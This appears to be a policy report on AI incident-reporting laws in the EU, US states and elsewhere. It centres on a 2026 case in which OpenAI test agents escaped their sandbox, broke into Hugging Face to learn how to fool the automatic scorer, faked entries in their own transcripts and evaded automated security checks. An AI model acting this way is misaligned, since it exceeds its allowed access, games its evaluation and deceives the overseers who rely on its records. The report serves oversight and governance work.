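# Mandatory Sharing of AI Safety and Security Information Among Developers, Deployers and Regulators

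## What information is shared, by whom and through what channels

AI safety and security information covers how AI systems fail, how attackers can break or misuse them, how they perform in tests and what people do with them. Most of it arises inside private companies, which until recently decided what to share, but governments have begun to require them to share some of it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. A year later, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared three more such laws, from California, New York and Illinois. The disputes now concern what companies must share, how quickly, and whether they should send it in occasional letters and forms or through permanent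 technical connections.

### What each party can see

A developer is a company that trains an AI model or builds an AI system; the EU's AI Act calls it a "provider". A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work or services, such as a hospital or an employer that screens job applications with AI. An authority is the public body that receives the information, whether or not it can impose penalties.

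The developer knows how it trained the model, how the model behaved in internal tests and what its unreleased models can do, but it often knows little about what happens after a sale. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes gaps in what both developers and deployers know. An employer using AI in hiring needs to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants, which only the developer can tell it. The maker of an image generator can do little about deepfakes unless it learns how others have adapted the tool and what has gone wrong. People affected by an AI system may not even know that it is being used.

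Authorities know less about any single system than its developer or deployers do, but they are better placed than any company to compare reports from rival companies and combine them with police information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, reviewed the evidence on the most capable models and found that outsiders lacked information on training data, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release.

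Sometimes the developer and the deployer are the same company. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. During this early use, no customer can notice a fault. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was in this situation in the summer of 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long chains of actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions, and they lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. They were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but without direction from any person they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident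 and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI had early signs of trouble before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, which it should not have been able to access. On July 5, the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or see its significance. Testing resumed, and the break-in began on July 11.

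Hugging Face noticed an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had run from end to end, and described it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company had already reported the intrusion to the police. It had reconstructed what the intruder did from more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not tell which model was behind the attack. It wrongly guessed that the model was either a publicly hosted one with its restrictions broken or a freely downloadable one.

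The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On July 20 they connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on July 21 the company made its role public. Until July 20 neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, although Hugging Face had a record of the attack and OpenAI had the agents' logs.

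OpenAI released its account in stages, starting with preliminary findings on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). In updates a week later, the company said it had told a software vendor about flaws that OpenAI's models had found, and that it was notifying the owners of other services where agents had used exposed credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July Hugging Face published 23 pages and OpenAI published seven bullet points. OpenAI released its full 37-page technical report on August 26. Forlini noted that the report omitted the prompt the researchers had given the agents and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published both code and evidence from its systems.

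On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside account written with the safety organization Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

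METR also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. It found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of meeting one another, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small trials. Arnold and Llerena had pointed out in July that outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and it took another month to find out.

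OpenAI chose the period this inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the May warnings, and it could redact anything not already public. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior, excluding the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It reported that, apart from what it noted in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

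OpenAI was generous within those limits, which changed the results. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected to the gaps, the company supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They learned only on their third visit that "PHASEONE", a label that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage of a project. Investigators who depend on invitations have reason to be tactful, and METR acknowledged that its drafting was influenced by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

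Authorities learned about the incident through several channels. OpenAI notified the EU, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by GovAI, an AI policy research organization. European Commission officials said on July 31 that they were in talks with the company, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Whether any law required a report is disputed. A California official told legislators that the incident fell below the state's threshold, the news site Mission Local reported, but Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable in Europe.

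American states have had to press OpenAI for details. Fifteen jointly demanded information, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California issued a subpoena and then, on November 16, sued. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that the state alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI answered that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organizations affected and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

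### Five kinds of information

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. Each law defines its own, narrower class of incidents that companies must report. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as when staff stop a test just before an agent uses a password it has found. By these definitions, the unauthorized internet access in late May was already an incident, although it had harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

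Incidents are only part of what companies could share, and the other kinds have different users and different clocks.

| Kind | Typical content | Who needs it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses | What happened, which model, what harm, what the company did | Those affected; authorities; developers running similar systems | Those affected at once; authorities a short notice first, causes later |
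| Security vulnerabilities | A flaw in a model or in other software, and how to reproduce it | Whoever can fix it, then everyone who uses the software | The fixer at once; others usually after the repair |
| Threat intelligence | An attacker's methods and the traces they leave | Security teams elsewhere; police | Hours or days, while the attacker still works the same way |
| Test results | What a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, how the developer tested them | Authorities; deployers choosing a system | Before release or wider internal use, then at intervals |
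| Records of use | Logs of instructions, actions and outputs | Investigators; developers and deployers tracing a fault | On request, provided someone has kept them |

One event can produce all five kinds of information. After the July break-in, OpenAI had an incident to disclose and software flaws to report to a vendor. Hugging Face had traces of the attack that other companies could look for. The break-in also showed what the models could do, which the test was meant to measure. The transcripts were the records of use, and METR could not have corrected the account of the motive without them.

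Faster reports can be less accurate. A report filed on July 21 would have reached an authority promptly but given the wrong reason for the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest filing a simple notice first and a thorough report later when preparing a full report would interfere with containing the damage. They would reserve urgent deadlines for a small group of the most severe events, and they think a case like Hugging Face's could have a slower one. A slower deadline is reasonable for an authority that wants to learn lessons, but it would not have suited Hugging Face, which spent those days rebuilding its systems without knowing who had attacked them.

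Sharing information more widely can also do harm. A description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers as much as defenders, and logs may contain trade secrets or customers' private conversations. But nobody can use logs that a company has deleted, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. The Decoder reported that METR has asked companies to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and to allow deeper investigation of the most serious cases, ideally by independent investigators.

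### Event reports, periodic reports and standing access

Companies send event reports when something has happened, and periodic reports on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, explains that the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and that the European Commission has issued a template for these reports. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, California's law uses both types, requiring companies to submit rolling summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents.

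Standing access lets an authority receive or query data continuously or on demand, without waiting for an incident. NTIA similarly distinguishes information that companies "push" out from information that others "pull" from their systems, and recommends a mix of the two, part compulsory and part voluntary. Access to a model is related but separate, since it lets an authority run its own tests but does not open the company's records. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the European Commission was seeking access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, while OpenAI had offered access to a new model of its own.

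In July 2026, each channel would have faced a different obstacle. A company can file an event report only once it notices the event, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20. An earlier report would have had to cover the May sightings or the July 5 outage, and the people who knew about one had not connected it to the other. A periodic report contains only what the company has measured. OpenAI did not discover that unauthorized communication between agents had been rising during training until it conducted a review after the attack.

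Standing access might have helped, depending on what it covered. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests, so a feed of its alerts would not have covered them. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The raw logs would have been hard to review because of their volume. The message board alone had about 1.2 million entries, and METR had to give much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes it sometimes took a while to catch. An authority with standing access would need comparable tools and people to use it.

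### What makes a data interface mandated

A mandated data interface is a technical connection that the law requires a company to provide or use. It has a technical specification with a fixed format, rules on who may connect, and a body that runs it.

The duty determines which companies must connect and what they must make available. The specification sets out how they do this. It includes a schema (the agreed fields, permitted values and formats that let a computer read and compare reports) and the method each side uses to prove its identity. The operating body admits and removes users, checks that data arrive in the correct form, fixes faults and protects the data it stores. This body could be the authority itself, an industry organization or a contractor.

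Existing arrangements have some of these parts. The EU's template rests on a legal duty and standardizes what a report contains, but a form does not by itself connect two computer systems. OpenAI has its own web form where customers can request the model documentation that the AI Act provides for. A deployer with ten suppliers could face ten such forms. Companies could ignore the specification if no law required them to use it, and staff would have to read and compare documents by hand if the law required sharing without a specification.

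The definition does not specify how much information the interface carries. It could carry only event reports, which a company's software would file in place of an employee, or it could give an authority standing access to test results or live logs. These two arrangements raise very different questions of cost, secrecy and trust, even if the engineering is similar.

### Three views of how information should flow

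There are three competing views on how information should reach those who need it. The first is that the law should compel companies to report defined events to a public authority by a deadline, because a company has little reason to volunteer bad news. Arnold and Llerena and GovAI want wider duties of this kind. Supporters of voluntary sharing think people speak more freely when the law protects them than when it threatens them. They would have companies exchange information with one another and with government under confidentiality rules and a safe harbor, a rule that limits penalties or legal use of a report against a company that reports promptly and in good faith. American policy has leaned this way. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that in October 2026 companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework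 that President Trump had laid out. The third view is that both kinds of report come too late and depend too much on what a company notices or chooses to include, so authorities should have standing data connections through mandated interfaces. These views can be combined, and GovAI would pair compulsory reporting with trial safe harbors. Their supporters still disagree about who should decide what an authority sees: the legislature in advance, the company case by case, or the authority when it sends a query.

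## What the law requires of AI companies today

Legislatures have so far required companies to report certain events, and none of the laws below sets up a permanent data connection. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting requirements, one for general-purpose models and one for high-risk systems. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a reporting requirement, but the United States has no federal equivalent.

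| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority | In practice December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
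| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Start of 2027 |
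| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A state agency | Start of 2027 |

### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers models capable enough to do damage across the EU market. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the annotated text of *Article 55*, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until a year later.

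The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss therefore does not qualify. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained of the confusion. For example, a company has to decide for itself how much damage to property is "serious". The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, whereas Article 55 governs the models inside them.

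The Code of Practice for general-purpose models fills some of these gaps. Signing is voluntary, and the Act lets companies rely on the Code to show that they comply. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI is a full signatory and gives two of the Code's deadlines: five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be short, but the developer must update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days.

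The five-day class matters most for the events of 2026 because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not in the Act's list of harms. Signatories have promised to report these breaches, but a company that has not signed can argue that the law does not cover a breach with no further consequence.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, signatories must also send the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. For their most capable models, they must update that report at least every six months. These reports cover models that are on the market or about to reach it, so a company can leave out a model it keeps for its own use.

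The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, it applies to breaches of the substantive rules, incomplete answers to the Commission and refusals to take corrective measures. act legal notes that, under the Commission's template for these reports, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so it applies to a different group of companies. The Act regulates these systems because of what people use them for, and Annex III lists many of the uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and controlling borders. A company can therefore have duties under Article 73 without having trained a large model. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) describes the article's purpose as giving early warning to market surveillance authorities, the national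 bodies that police product safety, so that they can spot harmful patterns and order corrections in time.

The definition of a serious incident is the same as for general-purpose models, but here the Act itself sets the deadlines. The developer must generally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The developer may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Article 55 has no such rule about preserving evidence. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the developer immediately.

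When the European Commission published the draft guidance, it expected the rules to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives December 2, 2027 as the start of a related duty for some deployers of Annex III systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Article 73 depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice developers of Annex III systems would have to report no earlier than December 2027. Until then, the EU's binding duty to report AI incidents applies only to developers of the largest models.

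The maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models. Latham & Watkins says authorities can also take other measures, including warnings, restrictions on distribution, withdrawal of the product and publication of the enforcement action. It also warns that affected users may sue.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws apply to developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. All three use the term "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena found that they define it identically. It has four branches:

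- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

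A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an American company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would therefore have no incident to report. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft.

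The states differ more on reporting deadlines. California gives developers 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis. They add that no known case of an AI system breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the states' shared definition. The deadlines apply only to events that meet it.

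Even when a developer must file a report, the state may learn little from it. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They want agencies to have the power to write more detailed rules and to investigate, because officials often cannot know which details they need until after a serious event.

California's periodic reports could give the state more information about unreleased models. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred, but only if the company has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a law without minimum standards for assessments rewards companies for doing fewer of them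 or doing them badly.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters, 2026). Only companies above the revenue threshold can be fined, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's 3% would be $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

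Older American laws cover some AI incidents without mentioning AI. Merken and Scarcella note that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. These rules protect investors and the people whose data was exposed. If a company sees an AI model behave alarmingly in a test, but no data leaks and investors lose nothing, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

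### The Hugging Face break-in under the state definition

Mission Local reported that a California official told legislators the break-in fell below the state's threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the branch on deception could apply. The incident has to meet all three of that branch's conditions.

New evidence of deception makes it hard to maintain that the agents hid nothing. In July, Arnold and Llerena allowed that the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. METR has since found faked entries in the transcripts, which count against that reading. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research also found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans.

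OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, so the second condition is arguably met too. Arnold and Llerena thought the remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions models carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. The agents did both, but the law counts such conduct only where it could contribute to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. According to The Next Web, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one and copied four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Someone could argue that agents able to do this to Hugging Face could do it to a hospital network. Arnold and Llerena answer that most improvements in AI models raise the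 possible consequences of misuse, and that this incident was far from mass harm.

The official's reading is defensible, but it depends almost entirely on that last condition. It also shows that the definition is hard to apply in practice. To know in July whether it had to report, OpenAI would have needed to know what its agents had tried to conceal, and investigators did not establish that until late August. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to have the answers before it reports, although the purpose of a report is to produce them.

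### The same break-in under EU law

In Europe, lawyers disagree about the harm and about whether the Act reaches internal tests at all.

On harm, Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the break-in, since it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. They note that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. Two of their four reasons for excluding the break-in are open to challenge. The agents obtained some private data, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so whether they infringed that right depends largely on whose data it was. Hugging Face also had to rebuild systems that an intruder had controlled, which a court might consider serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch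 conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The objection about testing is broader, because it would apply however great the harm. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (2026), written for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters points to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On this reading, Article 55 binds the developers of models already on the market. OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model that it never released. Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, and that the gap is structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

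The Act gives some support to the view that its duties begin before a model is released. Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of releasing and using it, and its paragraph on reporting refers to "serious incidents" without tying them to a released model. Under Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, developers should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A preamble can help a court interpret Article 2(8) but cannot override it. Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses this phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside the laboratory.

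Arnold and Llerena describe the agents as running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased one. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market by July, an incident that Sol helped to cause might be reportable even if the unreleased model is exempt. If Sol does not make the incident reportable, Küsters's reading of the exemption is stronger, and the Commission would need either a court willing to follow the preamble or an amendment.

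Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code of Practice, guidance or a dedicated mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that arise in tests before release. He draws a comparison with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. The Code would be the quickest of the three options, but it would bind only the companies that sign it.

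OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway, so nobody has had to settle the question. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

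News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web, following Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote that the company had not reported the event. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI formally reported only the most damaging of the three cases, which suggested to Euractiv that the company reads "serious" narrowly, as the wording permits. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki or did measurable damage, and The Next Web notes that unintended behavior with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline.

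The reporting deadlines would have mattered little in July, even if all these laws had been in force and had covered the break-in. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. New York's 72 hours would have run out on July 23, the Code's five days on July 25 and California's 15 days on August 4. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, before any of these deadlines. The internet access its staff saw in late May would not have met the harm tests in the EU or the states.

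### The AI Office's first enforcement test

The European Commission first used its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, declined to name the developers. The questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor models after release.

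In October the inquiry became more specific. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. The EU included Anthropic because its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One subject was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

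The Commission has stronger legal powers over these companies than any other authority, but its follow-up questions suggest that the documents had lacked basic information. According to Uuk, in November, four months after the break-in, it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had had effects, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An ordinary incident report would include the number of incidents and where they had effects.

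This was not yet a formal investigation by early December, although several outlets have called it an investigation. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not accused either company of a breach.

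If the Commission opens proceedings, the main charge may be poor risk assessment rather than failure to report. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would suit the Commission, since OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in and the duty to assess risks expressly mentions development. The research exemption, which lawyers had already raised in October, would still be an obstacle. The companies could also point out that the July events took place before the Commission could fine them, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

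Companies must answer the Commission's formal requests for information. Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can issue a second request, after which the company risks a fine for not replying. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and the Act allows it to demand access to the source code or to the model through an application programming interface, a connection by which one program queries another. This is the nearest thing in current law to a mandated data interface, but it covers only a particular evaluation and does not give access to a company's incident logs. The Commission can also order specific measures, restrict a model or remove it from the market, and impose fines. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and other organizations urged EU leaders to use all these powers. They also complained that the most demanding duties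 depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check those declarations.

A company can decide privately that an event was not a "serious incident" and not report it, but it cannot use that argument to leave a formal request unanswered. However, the authority has to know enough to ask, and it was outside researchers who uncovered the events at RubyGems and on the German wiki.

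### Duties in other countries

In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counted only two jurisdictions with mandates, one of which was China. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer it to the public to stop the output of illegal content when they find it, correct the model and report to the authorities. General rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give network operators four hours to report the more serious ones, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. These deadlines are far shorter than any in Europe or America. But neither set of rules was written with escaping AI agents in mind, since the cybersecurity rules cover attacks and failures on networks in general and the generative AI rules chiefly concern content.

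South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. This reporting requirement is closer to California's periodic summaries than to a duty to report each incident.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which was among the areas with the clearest gaps.

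One of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The company has since apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The EU and state laws would not have obliged it to do so, because they require companies to report to EU or state authorities, not to the victim or a foreign government. The AI Act does allow the Commission to pass information to countries with which it has a confidentiality agreement, as Arnold and Llerena note. The Commission could therefore in principle have informed Australia, but only if OpenAI had first reported the breach to the Commission.

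## The case for compulsory reporting to a public authority

A company that discloses a failure of its AI system risks lawsuits and bad press, while most of the benefit goes to rivals, who can avoid the same mistake, and to regulators, who learn what to look for. Supporters of compulsory reporting expect companies to share too little voluntarily, even when their staff are conscientious, and therefore want the law to require disclosure.

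### Why voluntary disclosure falls short

A report can reveal trade secrets to competitors, damage the company's reputation and give evidence to people who want to sue it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list these reasons not to report. They add that developers face a coordination problem, because one that reports while its competitors don't takes all the risks alone. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list comes partly from people at a company that would have to report.

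A reporting duty that binds every developer removes the coordination problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than companies that don't. Careful companies could also benefit. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, argued that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm caused by the least responsible one.

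Voluntary reports are a poor basis for statistics. An authority that receives ten voluntary reports of agents escaping from tests cannot tell whether there were ten escapes or a thousand. A company that reports five may be looking harder than one that reports none. Public figures are also hard to interpret. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collects its cases mostly from news reports, as Bommasani and colleagues explain. Bloomberg Government reported that incidents in the database rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, but the rise could reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more interest from journalists. Insurers need better numbers, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports.

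A reliable failure rate requires a measure of use as well as a count of failures, so compulsory reporting alone would not produce one. McGregor's model is aviation, where the government knows how safe flying is per mile. AI has no agreed equivalent of the mile. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies hosting models publish the number of downloads, queries or users, which would give a rough measure of use for public models. Only the developer has these figures for agents it runs internally. Companies and professionals also break reporting rules, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. Still, a mandate gives every company the same definition to apply, and an authority can penalize companies that fail to report.

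### The plans of 2024

Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers send governments information about their models, and that other developers and independent experts receive part of it. Only governments would see details of training runs and planned uses. All three groups would see risk assessments, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. To prevent free-riding, a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Developers might also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith.

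These incentives work best on companies that want to know what their rivals have learned. A developer that thinks it is ahead, or has a serious failure to hide, loses little by staying out. Kolt and colleagues therefore also described a compulsory version, with funding for the authorities, protection from liability, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, urged the government that year to set up incident reporting so that it could coordinate responses to major incidents and spot early signs of larger harms.

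The US government was already moving toward compulsory reporting. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to collect information from developers of powerful models. The department sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

Under the proposal, American companies would have had to notify the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. So would anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer each follow-up. The questions would have had to cover training activities, who held the model's weights and how they protected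 them, the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), and other matters of safety or national security. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

The rule would have required periodic reports, so officials could have asked about an unreleased model before anything went wrong. The bureau would have written its own questions, whereas California's law only requires summaries of whatever assessments a company has made of its internal use. But the rule would not have required a company to report a break-in when it happened.

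The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. That is a small burden for businesses that can afford such training runs. The answers would have been confidential under the Defense Production Act, the industrial preparedness law that gave the department its power to ask.

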